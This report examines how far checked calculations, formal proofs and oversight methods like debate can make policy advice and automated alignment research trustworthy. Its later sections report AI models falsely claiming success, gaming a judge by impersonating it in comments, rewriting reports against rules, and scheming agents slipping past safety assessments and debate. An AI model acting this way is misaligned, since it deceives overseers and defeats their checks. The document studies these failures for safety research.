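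Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks it is a much better measure than computing power, because companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing.

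Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models are rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

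OpenAI's published history supports this objection. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed nearly all the progress that followed.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. They could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

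The choice of tokens is a simple example. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −ln(p) of 130. If the first model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second divides it into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model, and its developer could comply by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its loss per token. Davidmanheim raises this problem for the actual proposal, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but companies would also have to agree on which text to use, and a model will do better on text that resembles its training data.

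People can game nontechnical measures too. England's health service once required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe in *What's measured is what matters* (2006) how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target. Because the recorded stays left out this wait, a proof that they were all under four hours could have been correct even though some patients waited longer.

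The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore obey the limit and still end up with a more dangerous model.

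The limit can still be useful, since Pachocki proposed from the start to combine perplexity with other measurements. But someone has to choose those measurements, set the threshold and decide what counts as a successor to current monitoring. A program can then check whether a model's loss is above 0.70, but people must still judge whether 0.70 is the right place to stop, especially as nobody knows which abilities a model would gain past that point.

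Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but METR struggled to estimate the last one. Lifland and colleagues would instead cap the computing power used for AI research. They do not expect any rule to replace judgment soon. Given the current state of risk assessment, they think contested decisions about blocking particular models are unavoidable, and they would rather the government made those decisions than the companies that built the models.

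## How much value do checked calculations and formalized arguments recover?

A government deciding whether to block a particular AI model would probably rely on a memo that mixes calculations with judgments. A program can check the calculations. If someone writes the memo's premises and conclusion in a formal language, a program can also check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. How much these checks improve the advice depends on where the memo's mistakes are.

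### A recommendation with four parts

Suppose a recommendation is right only if four parts of it are right, and that mistakes in the parts are independent. A calculation and a deduction are each right 90% of the time. Two judgments, such as which study to believe and which goal matters most, are each right 70% of the time. The recommendation is then right with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40.

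A checker that led people to correct every mistake in the calculation and the deduction would raise this to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Perfect judgment without a checker would raise it to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

If the calculation and the deduction are each right only half the time, the recommendation has a 12% chance of being right. Perfect checking quadruples that to 49%, the chance that both judgments are right. Checking can't raise it further, but it helps far more when the checkable work is unreliable to begin with.

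A long analysis can easily contain errors before it is checked. If an AI writes one with 200 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time, all 200 are right only 13% of the time. If the recommendation also depends on the same two judgments, checking the steps would raise the chance that it is correct from 7% to 49%. But the calculation behind the foundation's choice among influenza projects is so short that checking it adds almost nothing.

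The gain from checking also depends on whether errors in calculation and deduction are independent of errors in judgment. In the first case, the calculation and deduction are both right 81% of the time, and the judgments are both right 49% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, checking adds 9 percentage points. It would add nothing if everyone with good judgment also calculated correctly, and 19 points if all the miscalculations came from people with good judgment. Careless people probably make both kinds of mistake, so the true gain is likely to be below 9 points.

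The model also treats every mistake as fatal, whereas real mistakes differ in size and can magnify one another.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

A study of government debt shows how much a calculation error can matter compared with an analyst's choices. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff sorted data from 20 advanced economies by the ratio of public debt to national income. For 1946–2009, they reported average growth of about 3% a year when debt was between 30% and 90% of income, and −0.1% when it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending widely cited the study. Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which passed the US House of Representatives, called it "conclusive empirical evidence".

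In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report that they could not reproduce the result from the public data. They asked for the working spreadsheet and found several problems, including two plain mistakes. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Someone had also copied one figure for New Zealand as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

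The other problems were choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without explaining why, but had kept them for the United States. They had also given every country equal weight, however many years it had spent in the high-debt group. Herndon and colleagues preferred to give every year of data equal weight. They calculated average growth in the high-debt group under each combination:

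| Departures from Herndon and colleagues' method | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

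Correcting only the two plain mistakes would have raised the published figure from −0.1% to 0.3%, while changing only the choices would have raised it to about 1.9%. A verified spreadsheet would therefore still have shown growth falling sharply, from 3.0% in the group just below 90% to 0.3% in the group above it.

The excluded years and the equal weights each lower the result by only 0.3 points on their own, but together they lower it by 1.9, mainly because of New Zealand. It was in the high-debt group for five years, when its growth ranged from −9.9% to 11.9% and averaged 2.6%. The exclusions left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. That year would hardly matter as one of 96, but with equal country weights it counted for an eighth of the result, as much as the 19 years in which Britain averaged 2.4%.

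A proof assistant could not have determined whether either choice was right. Herndon and colleagues concede that there may be a case against giving Britain 19 times New Zealand's weight, because consecutive years in one country tend to resemble each other and so provide less independent information. A formal specification could still have helped, because proving that the spreadsheet matched its description would have required someone to write down which years it included. Readers could then have questioned the missing years in 2010 instead of 2013.

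Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the spreadsheet error and said they had always put more weight on medians than on averages. When they recalculated the medians with the full data and their own weights, growth was 2.5% in the high-debt group and 2.9% in the group with the next-highest debt. Their published medians were 1.6% and 2.9%.

Even the right number would not have settled the policy question. Quartz's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* explains that slow growth increases debt, because tax revenue falls and spending rises in a recession. The figures alone do not show whether debt also slows growth.

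### Statcheck

Psychologists have measured calculation errors across thousands of papers, so the evidence is not limited to one prominent study, which might be unusual. They use statcheck, a free program that finds statistical results in a paper and recalculates the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Papers typically report the p-value next to the test statistic and the sample-size figures that determine it, so a program can check whether the numbers agree.

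Researchers ran statcheck on more than 250,000 results published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. About half of the articles with usable results contained at least one p-value that did not match its own test statistic. In about 13% of them, a mismatch was large enough to change whether a result counted as significant. Of the individual results, 9.7% had a mismatch and 1.4% had one this serious.

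Correcting all of these p-values would have lowered the share of significant results only slightly, from 76.6% as reported to 74.4% by statcheck's calculation. But serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%).

Statcheck can detect a mismatch but can't identify which number is wrong. Suppose a paper reports "F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001". The p-value for those figures is about 0.31, so statcheck flags a serious error. But if the author misplaced a decimal point and meant 12.03, the p-value is about 0.00005, and the conclusion stands. Someone has to check the data to find out.

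The program's overall accuracy at its narrow task is between 96.2% and 99.9%, according to *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018). Using it in peer review also seems to reduce the mismatches that journals publish. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted the program and two similar ones that did not. Mismatches fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it. The journals were not assigned at random, so other policy changes may explain part of the difference.

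AI can look for a wider range of errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 check 2,500 published machine-learning papers for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas and invalid proofs. The model reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on where they were published, had at least one that might affect how readers interpret the results. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the 316 reported mistakes they checked. When Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, the model caught 60% of them.

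A checker like this recovers only part of the possible gain. In the four-part model, correcting 60% of the mistakes in the calculation and the deduction would raise the reliability of each from 90% to 96%. The reliability of the whole recommendation would rise from 40% to 45%, compared with 49% if every mistake in those two parts were corrected. Newer models would probably catch more, but deciding which mistakes matter still takes judgment. Of the 100 confirmed mistakes that the AI or a human reviewer rated as potentially substantive, both gave that rating to only 62. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out novelty and importance, which have no clear right answer.

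### Correct calculations that do not replicate

SCORE, a large American programme that drew on papers from 2009 to 2018, gives a rough idea of how often social science findings fail at different stages. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes the results.

Researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers. They reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% of the papers and exactly for 54%. Many of the failures may reflect missing information rather than wrong calculations. When the original researchers had shared both their data and their code, 91% of the results approximately matched the published ones, compared with only 38% when others had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

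Researchers retested findings from 164 papers using new data. Only 49% of the findings replicated, and the new effects were on average less than half as large as the original ones. Analysts who reanalysed the original data in their own way reached the published conclusion 74% of the time.

These figures suggest that ordinary social science resembles the model's first case, with fairly reliable calculations and larger problems elsewhere. They do not give exact error rates for each stage, partly because the tests covered different sets of papers. A failed replication is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) calculates that, with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often provide too little information to determine whether a finding replicated.

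### Validity and soundness

The deduction in the four-part model needs a different kind of check from the calculation. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true. For example, the argument "Every bank failure causes a recession, and this bank will fail, so there will be a recession" is valid but not sound, because many banks have failed without causing a recession.

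A proof assistant can certify that an argument is valid once someone has translated it into a formal language. It cannot in general certify that the argument is sound, but it can sometimes prove it unsound by deriving a contradiction from the premises. This shows, without any evidence about the world, that the premises cannot all be true.

### Gödel's argument for the existence of God

The most thoroughly formalized argument in philosophy is probably the ontological argument that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970. Ontological arguments try to prove that God exists from concepts alone. Another logician, Dana Scott, saw Gödel's notes that year and circulated a slightly modified version.

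The argument's basic notion is a "positive" property. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, gives Scott's axioms in plain words:

- For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is also positive.
- Being Godlike, which means having every positive property, is positive.
- Positive properties are necessarily positive.
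- Necessary existence is positive.

The proof begins by showing that every positive property is possible. If nothing could have a positive property, that property would trivially entail every other one, including its own negation. Both would then be positive, which the first axiom forbids. Since being Godlike is positive, a Godlike being is possible. Such a being would have every positive property, including necessary existence. So it is possible that a Godlike being exists necessarily, and in the logic Scott used, anything possibly necessary is true.

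Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to automated theorem provers, which confirmed that Scott's version is valid. Another program found a simple mathematical structure in which all of Scott's axioms hold, so they do not contradict one another. But *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016) reports that a prover called Leo-II derived a contradiction from Gödel's own axioms.

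The cause was a missing clause in a definition. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that entails all of that thing's properties, and Scott added that the thing must have the essence itself. Without this clause, "being different from itself" is an essence of everything, because nothing can have it and so it entails every property. A thing exists necessarily if something must have each of its essences. In Gödel's version, this would require something to differ from itself, which is impossible, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts the argument's other claims that necessary existence is positive and that every positive property is possible.

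Scott had added the clause because it seemed natural. In a mailing-list thread, *Odifreddi* (2022), Timothy Chow called the contradiction a minor, fixable bug, which is fair because one clause repairs it. But specialists had studied the argument for decades, and Benzmüller knew of nobody who had noticed the contradiction before the program Leo-II found it.

The provers also confirmed that Scott's axioms imply "modal collapse", the result that everything true is necessarily true. It would mean that if you had tea this morning, you could not have had coffee. Anyone who thinks some things could have turned out differently must therefore reject the logic or at least one of Scott's axioms or definitions. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (Benzmüller, 2026) uses Lean's command for listing axioms to show exactly which postulates each theorem depends on. Critics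 had disputed whether the argument needs a strong logic called S5, but a weaker one is enough.

None of this shows whether Scott's axioms are true. The single axiom "no Godlike being exists" is also consistent. The formal version also doesn't establish that "positive" means what a believer means by perfection, which is a question of statement fidelity. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) say the argument illustrates how all proofs depend on postulates and definitions that people may dispute.

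Sometimes a prover makes it easier to see what to dispute. Benzmüller and colleagues used one to find a much simpler version of the argument with three axioms: being Godlike is positive, any property entailed by a positive property is positive, and the empty property, which nothing has, is not positive. One property entails another if everything that has the first also has the second. A property that nothing has therefore entails the empty property, so it cannot be positive. Being Godlike is positive, so something must be Godlike. The proof is short enough for a sceptic to see that calling "Godlike" positive comes very close to assuming that God exists.

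Other philosophical arguments have gained in similar ways. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) reports that a reconstruction of Anselm's ontological argument had used three premises, but a prover derived the conclusion from one. Another project exposed an error in a published theorem about Plato's Forms.

### Impossibility proofs in moral philosophy

Ontological arguments matter little for policy, but formal arguments about values can matter. One proposal is to have AI write impossibility proofs in moral philosophy, which show that several attractive principles cannot all be true.

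In a well-known example Amartya Sen published in 1970, a prudish person and a lewd person have one copy of a racy novel. Either the prude reads it, the lewd person reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it personally than expose the lewd person to it. The lewd person would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it personally, and would least like it to go unread.

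One principle is that people should decide for themselves what they read. The prude doesn't want to read it, so it is better that nobody reads it than that the prude does. The lewd person wants to read it, so it is better that the lewd person reads it than that nobody does. Another principle is that an outcome is better if everybody prefers it, and both people prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it. The three rankings form a circle, so no outcome is best.

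Lean could check this proof, or a much longer one, and confirm that people have to give something up. That would not settle whether they should abandon the rule about unanimous preferences, limit people's control over their private choices or ignore preferences about what others read. Checking a proof also cannot show whether an impossibility result is worth having. A writer who favours the proposal asked Claude for three new impossibility results and thought one was mildly interesting but fairly obvious. Another followed directly from a definition, and the third was a trivial special case of Sen's theorem. A quick trial is weak evidence of what current models could do with more effort, but here too, it was easier to find a proof than to find one that taught anyone something.

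### Disagreement about premises

Once people accept that an argument is valid, they can argue about its premises instead. Their confidence in the premises limits how much they can consistently doubt the conclusion, because the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Someone who is 95% sure of each of Scott's five axioms, and accepts his definitions and logic, must be at least 75% sure that a Godlike being exists. Someone who accepts the same definitions and logic but gives that conclusion a 1% chance must have doubts about the axioms that add up to at least 99%, or about 20% per axiom on average. Others can then ask them which axioms they doubt and why.

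This works equally well for a policy memo. Two officials who disagree about rescuing a bank might find that they accept every step of the calculation and differ only over how likely the bank is to fail. They may never agree on that probability, but they would know what further evidence to look for.

Partial checking also leaves a dishonest author with fewer places to hide an error. Suppose a memo makes 50 claims and a reader has time to examine ten. If the author has falsified one at random, the reader has a 20% chance of examining it. If a program verifies 40 claims, the reader can examine the remaining ten. This protection is limited, because a dishonest author will expect the check and put the error where no program can find it, perhaps in a choice of data that looks reasonable. Confirmation-seeking AI analysts often got such choices past a reviewer. The author could also leave something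 out, which a reader may not notice even after examining every claim.

Honest work benefits too, if people put the time they save into the judgments. Suppose this raises the chance that each judgment in the four-part model is right from 70% to 75%. The recommendation would then be right 56% of the time instead of 49%, a gain of 7 points, compared with 9 from checking itself.

### False assurance

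When a program verifies part of a recommendation, people may trust the whole recommendation too much. Suppose a ministry gains one unit of value from following good advice and loses two from following bad advice. It should act only if the advice is more than two thirds likely to be right. In the four-part model, unchecked advice has a 40% chance of being right, and error-free verification raises that to 49%, so the ministry should do nothing in either case. But if officials see the word "verified" and assume the chance is 80%, they will act and lose about half a unit on average. Without the checker, they would not have acted and would have avoided this loss.

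The SCORE results show that a partial check can mislead. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared how findings did when researchers repeated the original analysis, tried other reasonable analyses, or collected new data. Success on one test was weakly correlated at most with success on another, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.30. Economics had one of the highest rates of reproducing the original analysis (70%) but the lowest rate of replicating with new data (43%), while education had the lowest reproduction rate (25%) and the highest replication rate (63%). These estimates are imprecise, but they don't support trusting economics papers more because their calculations check out.

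Finding a mechanical error can also mislead people by drawing attention away from larger problems. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) attributed the −0.1% figure to "a basic Excel error". Herndon and colleagues calculated that most of the distortion came from the choice of years and weights. A reader of the guide could conclude that correcting the formula would have fixed the study.

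None of these studies measured how readers respond to a partial certificate, so they don't show how often the harm outweighs the benefit. The harm should be smaller when the certificate comes with a list of every assumption it depends on. Lean produces such a list for a formal proof. For a policy memo, someone has to write the list by hand, and it will leave out any assumption that nobody noticed, such as the foundation's assumption that only three influenza projects were worth considering.

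## What can be relied on where proof is unavailable?

A program can check a memo's calculations, but people still need some reason to trust the memo's judgments. This need is most pressing in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. If AI speeds up its own development, alignment research may have to move very fast, and human researchers are slow and few. One proposal is to have AI do most of the research. People would then be using one AI's research to decide whether a more powerful AI is safe, and they might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

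### Automating the checkable part first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that people could do this in two stages. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate because people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Still, scientists can settle many disputes with further experiments or mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks their record is fairly strong. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the distant future, people can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to last.

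Much alignment research is ordinary science. For example, researchers can train a small model to deceive and test whether a tool detects the deception. Carlsmith would automate this kind of work first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test methods of evaluating AI work, including methods nobody has thought of yet. People would use the best methods to decide how far to trust AI with conceptual research, such as the overall argument that a new system is safe.

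Some of these methods examine the work and others examine how it was produced. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and how careful they were. For an AI, the equivalent evidence is how it behaves on tasks people can check, and what researchers can see of its internal workings.

Carlsmith acknowledges a weak point in the plan. Experiments on evaluation methods are easiest where researchers already know the right answers, and in conceptual research they usually don't. A method that helps people grade physics might not help them grade philosophy.

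A commenter on the essay objected that much of ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. The commenter had found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Each experiment would presumably give the same result if repeated. The commenter attributed the difference to a false assumption in one of them, apparently that a chemical has been reabsorbed once it has left the gap between the cells. A researcher who trusted only repeatable results might conclude that biology is messy and never notice the assumption.

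Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can evaluate a claim, not on the thinking needed to produce it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because experiments could test it. Similarly, once somebody suggests that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it, biologists can probably check the idea.

The reader answered that this works only when the AI makes a suggestion. A person can usually confirm a missing idea that an AI points out in a paper, but has nothing to confirm if the AI reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith expects the same difficulty to hold back AI in biology and in AI development, which gives companies strong commercial reasons to overcome it. It is reasonable to hope that they will, but he worries that the solution could come too late to help with alignment.

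### The overall safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study whether the next is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Releasing the agent requires an accurate estimate that shows a low risk. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but argue that the assessment could still be catastrophically wrong.

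This is because the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write an exact rule for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but anyone can tell whether an AI has found one. It is much harder to judge what a laboratory test reveals about a powerful AI in the world. Researchers cannot safely release such a system to see whether it causes a disaster, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, and then decide how much these measurements show.

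Human researchers get such questions wrong too, but later experiments usually expose the mistakes, as they did with the aether. An overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect an AI's errors to be harder to catch than a person's. Training on human approval leaves in the errors that reviewers miss, and an AI may also make mistakes that nobody would think to look for. For example, it might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI can produce far more research than people have time to read, and some of its arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. Agents that share training data and weights are likely to share mistakes.

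Many current AI errors are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, which a reviewer could discover by running the code. It is hard to establish whether subtler errors are more common in AI research than in human research, because nobody can count errors that have gone unnoticed.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Even if every paper is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine the findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all ten depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

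An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose researchers initially give the agent a 20% chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten only once in 1,024 attempts, so the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming agent would then pass every test, the chance that the agent is scheming is about 1 in 40, a hundred times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

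This can happen without any agent sabotaging anything. The error lies in treating the papers as separate evidence, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would not find it. Researchers can draw a network of the dependencies they know about and calculate with it, but they can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. They could also ask an AI to pick out a few decisive papers, but then they would have to trust its judgment in choosing them.

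### Debate

Scalable oversight, the search for ways to help people evaluate AI work they could not judge unaided, has produced several substitutes for proof. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one AI writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by citing the manual for a library the function uses, and the second replies that the manual describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

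A dishonest debater can avoid being caught by splitting a false claim into parts that nobody can check. Suppose the debater falsely claims that a huge number is prime. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that it is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which to challenge.

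*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. One AI, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and another, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a person judges only the final, narrowest claim. If exactly one of 100 parts is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover gains very little because no estimate is far off.

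Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover without much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. In their definition, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority, so a one-quarter chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time, and ρ is 4. If an argument has 100 steps and needs all of them, a 1% chance of error in each could do the same, so ρ is 100. The guarantee weakens as ρ grows, so long chains of delicate reasoning suit a proof assistant better than this kind of debate.

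The theorem depends on its definitions. In an earlier version, the main result was wrong because of its definition of stability, and three of the authors found and corrected the mistake. The theorem also assumes that the person answers the last question correctly. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, doubt this will hold for safety assessments, because someone may still have to judge how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, however finely the debaters divide the argument. They also think existing debate methods do not handle correlated evidence well enough.

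### How debate works in practice

Experiments with human judges provide some support for debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading an AI debate. About half of the participants began with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% (guessing would give 50%). When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, their accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 49%. The adviser argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. Debate therefore seems to correct some mistaken beliefs, but judges were still wrong about two times in five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

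Rhetoric can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people each read a debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to include jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only the rewrites that had influenced at least one AI judge. They left the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not point out the tricks. A live opponent might reduce the effect, but an AI trained to win might find better tricks.

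Weaker AI judges could save human labour, but debate helps them less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI criticize another's answers to coding and logic problems, which helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings. They suggest debate works when, as in those three pairings, the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique provided most of the benefit.

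Debate can also improve training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker AI judge. The model soon learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. When the researchers also trained a critic to attack each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the program.

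This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could measure whether the answers were right, and they have not yet tested the method on fuzzy tasks. On those tasks, a developer might not notice that a critic was winning for the wrong reasons.

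### Training on checkable tasks

Another hope is that an AI trained on work that people can check will also do well on work they can't. Some skill carries over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Its score on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4% to 30%. The same model reached 61% when they trained it on conversations, using ratings from an AI trained on human preferences. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, also scored 30%, so more of the same training may not close the gap.

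People can also recognize good conversation. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about writing, and they attribute AI's skill at it mainly to direct feedback on similar tasks. AI's skill at conversation and writing does not show that it will be as capable at tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

A checker may also reward something other than the intended skill. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes AI solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. For example, a problem may call for mathematical analysis, but the model finds the numerical answer by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Every step is correct, but the solution doesn't use the skill the problem was meant to test. In a sample of 300 solutions, two AI auditors each flagged about 26% as shortcuts and a third flagged 46%. Training on such problems could make a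 model good at finding numbers without improving its analysis.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents trained on some kinds of checkable task became better at a kind left out of their training, but rule-breaking carried over too. One agent ran a check and then rewrote truthful reports by hand, although the rules specified how it had to produce its evidence. The effects of training that included feedback about safety also carried over to new kinds of task, so what carries over depends on what the training rewards.

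Honesty has a similar problem. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing then raises its expected score however unsure it is. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c is 3. A trainer can impose this penalty on mathematics problems. On a research question with no known answer, nobody can tell when to apply it, so the trainer has to hope that the habit of admitting ignorance carries over from mathematics.

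To find out whether an AI's skill at one task has carried over to another, people need to evaluate it on the task they care about. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. The two tasks look similar, but if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may learn their flaws. A good theory of how skills carry over would make it unnecessary to check each case, but researchers don't have one yet.

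### Rubrics and AI juries

A rubric, a list of criteria for grading a piece of work, is like a partial specification in ordinary language. The foundation choosing among influenza projects could require each proposal to name its main risks and give evidence for its chance of success. This would help reviewers judge consistently and notice omissions. But reviewers could not use it to determine whether the vaccine's chance of success was 5% or 3%. As with a formal specification, whoever writes the criteria must also already know what makes the work good.

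Because human graders are expensive, developers often have AI models apply rubrics, sometimes as a jury. Juries help less than their size suggests because the judges' errors can be strongly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations among copies of the same judge of between 0.94 and 0.97 for one family of models and around 0.7 for a second. By the same arithmetic as for copies of an AI analyst, a hundred judges are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95, and to about one and a half at 0.7.

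Mixing models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialized judging model was confidently wrong, and a jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. "Wrong" here means different from the reference answer. Some of the reference answers may themselves be mistaken, but a developer could not tell from the jury's vote whether they were.

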